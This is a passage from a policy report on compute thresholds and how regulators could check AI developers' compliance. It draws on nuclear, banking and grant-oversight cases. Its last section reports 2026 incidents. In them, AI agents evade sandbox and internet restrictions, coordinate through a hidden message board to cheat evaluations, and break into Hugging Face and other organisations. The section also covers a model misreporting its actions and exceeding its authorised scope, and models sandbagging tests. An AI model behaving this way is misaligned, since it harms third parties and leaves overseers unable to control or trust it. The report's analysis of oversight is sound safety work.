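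The EU plans to give data centres public sustainability labels from August 2027, based on their reports. One of the two main grades is based on a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, so an operator could improve its grade by overstating its computers' energy use. Buyers and investors are likely to use the labels, which would give operators more to gain from such an error. But Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) says the draft rules leave auditing as an option to be considered in a review due by the end of 2028. A regulator that used compute reports to decide who needed a licence would have to start checking them before companies had that much to gain from an error.

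### Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has resident inspectors who work full-time at nuclear plants. Each plant must run a corrective-action programme, in which staff record faults and track repairs. Under an oversight process introduced in 2000, the NRC grades findings by colour. Where it can calculate the risk, the grade depends on how much the problem adds to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core.

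| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The plant corrects the problem, and inspectors check a sample of its work |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC makes an extra inspection of the cause and the correction |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | The NRC makes a broader inspection |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | The NRC inspects most intensively and may order a shutdown |

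In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from a cracked nozzle and corroded through about 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the reactor's pressure.

The plant's staff had recorded the warning signs. They had found boric acid on the lid during earlier refuelling shutdowns but hadn't removed all of it or established where it came from. A report from April 2000 included a photograph of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. Staff also had to change clogged filters in a radiation monitor unusually often, and treated the clogging as a maintenance problem. Staff completed a series of tasks under the programme, but nobody connected these tasks or required proof that the leak had stopped.

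The resident inspectors missed the corrosion too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 2004 that inspectors knew of several signs of leakage but didn't recognise their importance. The NRC also inspected the plant less because it considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer. In 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to check theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked for more time, and the NRC let Davis-Besse run until February 2002.

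After the hole was found, the same regulator got a thorough correction. The NRC rated the failure red in 2003, and FirstEnergy replaced the lid and had to satisfy a special NRC panel before restarting. The plant earned nothing from electricity during the two-year shutdown, which probably mattered more than the $5.45 million fine in 2005. The incentives had clearly changed, but one case isn't enough to prove that the threat of a longer shutdown produced the improvement.

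A compute authority could copy the shutdown more easily than the colour ratings. Engineers can estimate how a faulty pump changes the chance of core damage, but there is no accepted way to calculate how an extra 10²⁴ FLOP changes the chance of a catastrophe. However, shutting down a cluster may be less effective than shutting down a reactor, because the company may still have a copy of the model.

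### Silicon Valley Bank

In banking, supervisors inspect confidential records and issue written findings, which the Federal Reserve calls "matters requiring attention" or, if urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention". The bank proposes corrections, and supervisors check the work before closing a finding. If progress is too slow, supervisors can move to an enforcement agreement or order.

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed on 10 March 2023, about three times the average at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. Supervisors had issued six findings in November 2021 about how the bank managed its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay depositors who wanted to withdraw. In August 2022 they began work on a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement. They still hadn't finished it seven months later, when depositors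 withdrew $42 billion in one day.

Staff at Davis-Besse had completed tasks without removing the cause of the problem. The findings about the bank rightly stayed open, but the bank could keep operating much as before. It had roughly tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, and the review concluded that supervisors hadn't fully understood its weaknesses as it grew or done enough to make it correct those they had found.

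The count of 31 findings is weaker evidence than it appears. The findings varied in importance. Interest-rate risk was central to the bank's failure, but supervisors didn't issue a finding about how the bank modelled it until November 2022. The review also doesn't show how many banks with as many findings survived. The Federal Reserve was examining its own conduct, although it could use confidential files that an outside researcher couldn't.

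AI developers can also grow faster than their regulator planned for. If a company tripled its computing capacity between inspections and the regulator still supervised it as a small developer, the regulator would repeat the Federal Reserve's mistake. Chip purchases and cloud bookings could reveal such growth earlier than an annual inspection would.

### Repeated findings on federal grants

The US agencies that oversee grant recipients' corrective action plans often fall behind. In 2017, the Government Accountability Office examined parts of five federal departments and found widespread weaknesses in their procedures for issuing management decisions on time. It also found that agencies often had no risk-based method for dealing with serious or recurring findings. An agency could therefore receive the same finding about a recipient in successive years without responding to the repetition.

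Some audits were too weak to rely on. In 2007, a group of federal inspectors general published a review of 208 grant audits. They estimated that about half of all such audits were acceptable and more than a third unacceptable. The acceptable audits in the sample covered more than 90% of its grant money, so the problem was mostly at smaller recipients. The review predates the current grant rules, but it covered a broad sample.

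Grant agencies may be reluctant to use their strongest penalties, because cutting off a grant for housing or school meals harms the people it was meant to help. A compute authority could usually stop a training run without interrupting a public service. Stopping inference without disruption would be harder if hospitals or businesses already depended on the model.

### Which features helped?

A resident inspector can notice a change within hours and ask the people involved about it. Davis-Besse shows that the inspector also needs enough expertise to recognise a serious problem and a manager willing to act on it. Staffing should be easier for AI than for grants. Two inspectors for each company covered by the 2024 US draft rule would have required at most 30 people, though that is nearly as many as the 36 in the EU's model evaluation unit.

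The best comparative evidence is about whether the people who check compliance are independent. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own environmental auditor, and auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

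The experiment tested several changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It is still better evidence for independent closure than Davis-Besse or Silicon Valley Bank, because it included a comparison group. A developer's auditor would be tempted to report a compute total just below 10²⁵ FLOP, much as a pollution auditor is tempted to report a reading just below the limit. The authority could assign and pay the auditor, and charge developers a fee to cover the cost.

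Grading findings helps an authority decide where to send its staff, but a finding graded as minor can result from a serious problem that nobody has understood. Repeated minor findings should therefore trigger a new investigation of the cause. For example, several unexplained 1% gaps in a project's chip-hours might deserve more attention than one 3% gap explained by a repair record.

Deadlines worked poorly when the regulator extended them or took months to prepare the next step. FirstEnergy's experience after the hole was found suggests that it works better to bar a company from resuming the activity until someone independent has accepted the correction. None of these cases compared the two approaches, so the evidence is only suggestive.

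### Could corrections keep up with a training run?

The delays in other fields are long compared with the five months that 20,000 H100s would need to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Delay | Length | Five-month runs that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Australian financial firms: from breach to report, on average | 534 days | 3.5 |
| Australian financial firms: from breach to final compensation, on average | 632 days | 4.2 |
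| Davis-Besse: from the photograph to discovery of the hole | 23 months | 4.6 |
| Silicon Valley Bank: from the liquidity findings to failure | 16 months | 3.2 |
| US grants: from breach to management decision, in the slow example given earlier | 27 months | 5.4 |

The Australian averages come from ASIC's *Reportable situations*, a review of 14 licensees, and may not be typical of the industry. An investigation took 39 days on average, so most of the 534 days passed before the firm began investigating or after it had finished. Compute meters could shorten the delay before an investigation because they record use as it happens. An authority that received the readings daily could detect an overrun the next day.

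Faster detection wouldn't help if the authority then spent seven months drafting an agreement. The licence has to state, before training begins, when training must stop. Nuclear plant licences already set operating limits and state how many hours an operator that exceeds one has to shut down. The operator can't wait for the NRC to issue a finding. Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary, but the rule had no effect while staff failed to recognise the leak.

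A compute limit is easier to apply automatically, through the job scheduler. The company could appeal while the cluster was paused. Finding the cause and testing the correction would take longer and could continue afterwards. Pausing 20,000 rented H100s would cost a company about $1.2 million a day at $2.50 per chip-hour, so the authority would need someone available to hear an appeal within days and a way to compensate the company if the meter was wrong.

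## How well does training compute predict a model's risk?

An authority that pauses a training run at a compute limit assumes that more training would make the model more dangerous. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, divide that assumption into three steps. More compute tends to reduce a model's "loss", which measures how badly it predicts its data, such as the next word in a text. A lower loss usually comes with greater capabilities. Greater capabilities can mean greater risk, because people can misuse them and more people come to depend on the model. Each step has exceptions, so Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They still consider it the best first filter.

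### Why start with compute?

The main practical advantage of training compute is that developers can estimate it before they train a model, because they have to plan the data and book the chips in advance. A regulator that waited for test results or user numbers would learn about the model only after the developer had trained or released it.

Compute is also hard to manipulate, because a company that trains the same design with less compute normally gets a weaker model. By contrast, it could lower a benchmark score without making the model less capable. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because reaching it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP of compute costs about $7 million and 10²⁶ FLOP about $70 million, assuming optimistic rental prices.

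Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute as a filter: it would identify models that could cause large-scale harm, and the developers of those models would have to investigate the risk. Regulators generally shouldn't use it to decide which safeguards a model ultimately needs. Heim and Koessler compare the filter with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. A large user count gives officials a reason to examine a platform, though it doesn't prove that the platform is harmful.

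Even some companies that want the EU's threshold changed accept part of this argument. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, prefers capability tests but calls compute the most appropriate measure for now, ahead of the amount of data or money that went into a model.

### How strong is the link?

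Recent evidence links training compute to capability across the industry. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to growth in training compute, which increased almost 5,000-fold over the period studied. Improvements shared by all developers made training 7.5 times more efficient over the same period. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that accuracy rose with estimated compute on two benchmarks, although newer models beat older ones trained with equal compute.

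Training compute is a less reliable predictor for individual models, which are what a regulator has to judge. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* also found that developers' own techniques can change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. If one company needed 10²⁵ FLOP, another might need only 1.6 × 10²³. Results varied considerably even between models from the same developer.

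Epoch AI tested the link in reverse by estimating several models' compute from their benchmark scores, and its estimates were within a factor of 2.2 of the true figure on average. That is fairly close, but the test covered few models and left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI uses the same method to estimate compute for closed models such as GPT-4o when the figures are missing, so those estimates can't serve as independent evidence that compute predicts scores. Direct compute data are scarce for recent closed models, according to a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. This makes the relationship between compute and scores hardest to measure for the models that matter most to a regulator.

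Capability is also an imperfect guide to risk. A model that is good at hacking does less damage if defenders use it first to fix their software. More capable models may make fewer mistakes, but Heim and Koessler found no data on whether this outweighs the danger of people relying on them more.

### Do smaller models disprove the link?

Hooker is the best-known critic of compute thresholds, for her paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her examples include Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters but easily outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon 180B. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

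These comparisons use parameter counts, but a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. By the 6 × P × D formula, training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while training 176 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes 5.3 × 10²³. Hooker's examples are therefore good evidence against judging a model by its size, but weaker evidence against judging it by its training compute.

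Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, work best for predicting loss. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved fairly predictably as compute grew, but others have improved erratically or appeared suddenly. Hooker found no scientific justification for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP as the point where danger increases.

Heim and Koessler treat the same uncertainty as a reason to examine the largest models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) similarly warns that more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities that nobody has seen before. This argument works well for a duty to notify and test, because officials can ask for information and tests without knowing exactly where danger begins. It works less well for the EU's AI Act, which also requires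 safeguards once a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the provider wins an exemption.

### How fast does a fixed threshold lose its meaning?

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and falls by a factor g each year, then after t years it is:

C(t) = 10²⁵ ÷ gᵗ

The table applies this formula to four rates. The last column assumes 40% utilisation. At the start, the same training would have taken 1,000 H100s almost ten months.

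| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Training time on 1,000 H100s after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 73 days |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 33 days |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 8 days |
| Twentyfold | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²² FLOP | 18 hours |

Researchers disagree about which row is closest to the truth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that efficiency had improved more than 10,000-fold in ten years, an average of at least 2.5-fold a year. The figures in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* span a much wider range. Spread over three years, for example, the 7.5-fold shared improvement would average about twofold a year, while the fall of up to 8,000-fold in the compute needed for modest capabilities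 would average up to twentyfold a year.

Part of the disagreement comes from a statistical choice. The calculation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) attributes more of the observed progress to efficiency if extra compute is assumed to help less. The rate of efficiency improvement may also differ between small and large training runs. The 8,000-fold fall applies to capabilities well below the frontier, so twentyfold a year probably overstates the change for a capability that first required 10²⁵ FLOP.

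Even a threefold yearly drop in the compute needed for a given capability is fast compared with the pace of legislation. At that rate, a capability that first appeared at 10²⁶ FLOP would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 25 months, or in about 15 months if the yearly drop were sixfold.

Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually and that the threshold may not need to fall as fast as the compute requirement. Society can use the interval to strengthen its defences, which makes the same capability less dangerous. But the interval may be short. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expected frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year, including through open models that run on a personal computer.

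Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds speed up gains in training efficiency, because companies can avoid scrutiny by using less compute. The added incentive is probably small, since efficient training already saves them money.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Distillation lets a developer transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one. Suppose a company trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including one trillion generated by a 400-billion-parameter model. Training would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating the synthetic data would take another 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The EU would count a total of 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of its threshold, because it excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

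Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the smaller model may still fall in the EU's highest category, since the law also allows classification by other indicators and benchmarks. If one company made both models, the Commission should already know about the larger one, but it might not know about a second company that had bought the larger model's outputs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats distillation as a serious enough distortion to leave distilled models out of its efficiency estimates.

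Reinforcement learning has more visibly changed the relationship between training compute and capability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was the leading example, defended thresholds by arguing that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 appears to have broken this pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 performed better on many useful tasks.

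Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, the first large training run, as for post-training. New techniques for reasoning models then made extra reinforcement learning much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that developers could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the earlier pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million. The estimate is rough, and the saving depends on the benchmark.

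GPT-4.5 was an earlier example of a large training run that produced a disappointing model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months. Further growth would then require larger total budgets, so Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but doesn't appear to have published its training compute, so the prediction is hard to check.

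In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. Post-training has since grown, which weakens the case for that rule. The EU's cumulative total now looks like the better choice, although it wouldn't measure how much the extra compute improved the model.

Which of two models used more compute can also depend on what a report covers. Epoch AI thought that developing GPT-5 as a whole, including experiments, had probably taken more compute than developing GPT-4.5. A regulator that collected figures only for final training runs would have seen a decrease from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

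### What can a model gain after training?

A user or company can improve a finished model's results by running it for longer, which adds nothing to its training total. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem in 5% of its attempts and software can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If the model has 200 billion parameters and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, 50 attempts take about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do that in about eight minutes. Making repeated attempts is less useful for problems where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

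Hooker cites estimates that improvements of this kind, along with others made after pre-training, can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to 20. She also says that tools that search for current information could make a model more useful for cyberattacks. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one system might need only 10²⁴ in another that does more work at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured. None of the training thresholds Ansari examined places any duty on inference.

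Heim and Koessler don't expect such techniques to let a model skip several generations of training, and they note that some of them work better on larger models. They suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. A tenfold margin would cover a fivefold gain but not a twentyfold one, and it would bring many more models under the rules.

### Biological models

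The link between compute and risk is weakest for specialised models. Heim and Koessler found little research on scaling laws for biological tools, such as protein-structure predictors. Data quality matters much more for these tools than for general-purpose models, and they need roughly 100 times less compute. Epoch AI found no biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a general threshold would miss the whole field.

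The lower biology threshold in Executive Order 14110 didn't clearly solve the problem. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six without clearly presenting more risk than earlier models. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds made sense in biology, though they thought one might suit language models with a biological focus. For the narrower tools, a rule based on the training data or what the model can do would make more sense.

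### Which models end up on the wrong side?

A false positive is a model above the compute threshold that poses no serious risk, and a false negative is a dangerous model below it. No one can calculate reliable rates for either error because there is no agreed list of dangerous models. Epoch AI has counted 33 publicly disclosed models with estimated training compute of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, in a list that ends around mid-2025. Another 22 might also exceed that level. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP.

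The table adds a figure for DeepSeek-R1-0528 from *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum post that also gives a much higher estimate for GPT-4.5.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? | Above 10²⁶ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 3 × 10²⁴, pre-training only | Probably not | No |
| o4-mini | No figure; likely below 10²⁵ | Probably not | No |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Probably | No |
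| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Probably not |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵, or 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Disputed |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶, speculative | Yes | Uncertain |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

A training-compute threshold can miss a more capable model and catch a less capable one. DeepSeek-R1-0528 can reason through difficult problems and is almost certainly more capable than the older Mistral Large, yet only Mistral Large is likely to exceed the EU's threshold. Epoch AI's list also includes video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which might produce convincing fakes but are unlikely to help anyone break into a computer network.

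A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP reduces false positives but misses more leading models. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is below about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU's threshold would have caught many models that California's would have missed. The two estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of roughly five to nine and fall on opposite sides of 10²⁶, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to estimate compute when the developer doesn't publish a figure.

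Both thresholds will cover more models as training runs grow. Extrapolating from current trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. If the EU's evaluation unit stayed at its August 2026 size of 36 people, it would have about three to nine models per person.

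### Should the threshold move?

Both the industry submission and Erben et al. recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. On Epoch AI's estimates, that would have removed almost all of the 33 models on its list. Preserving the capability level behind the original threshold would instead require lowering it to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years, if the compute needed to reach that level falls by a factor of three each year.

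Heim and Koessler recognise that better efficiency is a reason both to lower the threshold, because smaller runs become more capable, and to raise it, because more start-ups and universities can reach it. A regulator has to decide whether the threshold should mark a level of danger or keep the workload manageable, because one number can't do both for long.

Tying the threshold to the frontier would avoid repeated decisions about where to set it. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that is always one-tenth of the training compute of the largest model. If that model were Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. But if the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, today's largest model would fall below the threshold after 17 months, although it would be no less dangerous in itself. One company's unusually large run would also raise the threshold for everyone,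 and regulators would have to know about that run to calculate it.

Hooker prefers to select the top 5–10% of models each year, ranked by an index of several risk measures. She compares this with the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and moves as incomes change. The method gives evaluators a predictable workload and considers models already in use. However, a 10% cutoff selects 30 of 300 models regardless of whether five or a hundred of the 300 are dangerous. An index can also change when researchers revise its method, as happened to the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

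Regulators could also adjust compute for efficiency. "Effective compute" is the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to match a model's performance. If efficiency triples each year, 10²⁵ FLOP today is equivalent to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the methods of two years ago. Effective compute tracks capability more closely than raw compute does, but researchers disagree about how to measure performance, and regulators would need to know more about a company's methods. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation for now.

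The most convincing remedy is to use compute only as a trigger for evaluation. A developer that exceeded the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needed. Precautions such as stronger security could start during training and end if they proved unnecessary. A false positive would lead to some testing rather than permanent restrictions. The approach has support from both sides of the debate, and Ansari considers thresholds a useful pre-screen but inadequate on their own.

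It depends on the tests. Heim and Koessler warn that evaluators can't easily prove that a model lacks a capability, that small changes to a question can alter the result, and that a company, or even the model itself, might deliberately lower the model's score.

The details of a test can also create loopholes. The industry submission proposes allowing a capability test instead of a compute threshold, which would let each company choose whichever was easier to pass. A modified model would pass the test if it scored no higher than the original in a majority of relevant categories. The submission lists six, including software engineering and the ability to act autonomously. A model that improved only in those two would pass, even though they could be the most important for hacking.

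A regulator that evaluates only models above a compute threshold will miss dangerous models below it, so it needs a second way to find them. Epoch AI looked for models that might exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by checking public leaderboards for any that scored at least as well as the weaker models known to be above that line. A regulator could probably run the same check every few months with little effort, and send the highest scorers for testing, whatever their compute. The check would still miss models that companies use only internally and models that nobody has entered on a leaderboard.

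## Which risks would a compute report miss, and what would reveal them?

A model that OpenAI never released did most of the damage in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. In September, OpenAI shelved a new model because of its behaviour in safety tests. Neither company has published compute figures for these events, so any account of what a compute report would have shown is an inference, though the companies have disclosed enough for a rough one.

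### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, several models that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack came mainly from a research model meant only for internal use, running with fewer safeguards than the company's public products. Each agent, a copy of a model working through a task by itself, should have had no internet access and no contact with agents on other tasks, but the agents got around both restrictions.

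METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says the main driver was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions, whereas METR thinks they mostly wanted to learn how the exercises were scored. Both link the behaviour to exercises that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board.

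Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant the earlier activity was, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced a breach. OpenAI had software that monitors an agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning), but wasn't running it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

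The research model would probably have looked ordinary in a training-compute report, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models. An official would at least have learned that a large unreleased model existed and could have asked how OpenAI was testing it. But the official couldn't have predicted the attack from the training total. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, which doesn't increase a model's training compute, could reduce the tendency to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure in these exercises more than a hundredfold.

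The attack would have been hard to distinguish from other work in an inference-compute report. Suppose each of the 700 attacking agents processed 10 million tokens with a 200-billion-parameter model. At two operations per parameter for each token, that comes to 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 80 chip-days on H100s at 40% utilisation. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could do this in 12 minutes. The real figure could be much higher, because METR calls the transcripts extremely long and OpenAI withheld some of the numbers, but even ten times as much compute would take that data centre only two hours. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and it would have accurately reported all of their compute as evaluation.

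The inference report would have been more useful with a separate line for monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. If OpenAI had been required to report monitoring separately for each type of work, an official might have noticed that the hacking evaluations had no monitoring. The line would show that a monitor was running but not whether it worked.

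### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models were supposed to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. In one run, the model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

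While gathering records for METR in August, Anthropic found another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which the first search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used automation to review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further cases as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developer intends). It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The company said it had relied too heavily on what the models claimed to believe.

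The four incidents involved seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Even if every run had lasted 34 hours on its own eight-GPU server, the total would be about 1,900 GPU-hours, or around 80 chip-days. An inference report would probably have listed the runs as tests of a plausible length on the expected machines. The useful evidence was outbound network traffic from an environment that should have had none, and compute reports don't cover network traffic.

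### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to weigh persistence on difficult tasks against the risk of unauthorised actions. The company doesn't appear to have published the test results.

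The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, according to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. Even if each of the three models took more compute to train than the one before, the totals wouldn't have shown that this behaviour first improved and then got worse. The inference total for GPT-6.1 Astra's tests would have been no more informative, because a test uses about the same compute whether the model passes or fails.

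### Could compute records confirm a pause?

Compute records are better suited to checking that a company has stopped training. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. In September, another OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions during training. According to Mint, OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool-using inference with its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

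No outside authority appears to have verified these pauses. If a company stopped using 20,000 H100s that had been running at 40% utilisation, it would forgo about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP over two weeks, nearly the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A gap that large should be obvious in job logs, cloud bills and power readings.

The records would have to cover every cluster the company owned or rented, including the weeks before the pause for comparison. For each job, they would need to state:

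- the model and the saved version it started from
- whether the job was training, evaluation or inference, and whether the model had access to tools
- the number of chips and the start and end times

The company could also record a digital fingerprint of each paused model's latest version at the start and end of the pause. Matching fingerprints would show that the stored version hadn't changed, although someone could have trained a copy.

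The chips would probably still be busy during a pause. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations during its pause and expanded its monitoring. Reinforcement learning also uses inference to generate attempts, so inference can be part of training. An inspector who saw a steady power reading would need the job logs to tell whether the pause was real.

A pause can also be worded in a way that is hard to check against compute use. OpenAI's two-week training pause applied to models intended for deployment, but the model behind the July attack was only for internal research. OpenAI restricted that model separately by isolating its weights, and also halted some frontier inference on its research clusters. An inspector checking only the training pause would have to know what the company intended to do with each model.

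Anthropic's pause is even harder to confirm because it applied to certain "environments", the sets of tasks and automatic scoring used to train a model. A company could drop a tenth of its environments and train longer on the rest without changing its compute total. To confirm the pause, an inspector would need a list of the environments and a log of when the model trained on each one.

The length of a pause doesn't show whether the pause achieved anything. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that laboratories should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not just wait for a fixed period. Compute records could confirm that a company had paused for two weeks, but officials would need test results to judge whether it was ready to resume.

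The chips proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* could let a company prove, without revealing exact figures, that no model it trained on a particular set of chips used more than an agreed amount of compute. That would help with a pause defined as a compute ceiling, but not with one defined by a model's purpose or training environments, unless the chips could verify those too.

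### What would reveal the other risks?

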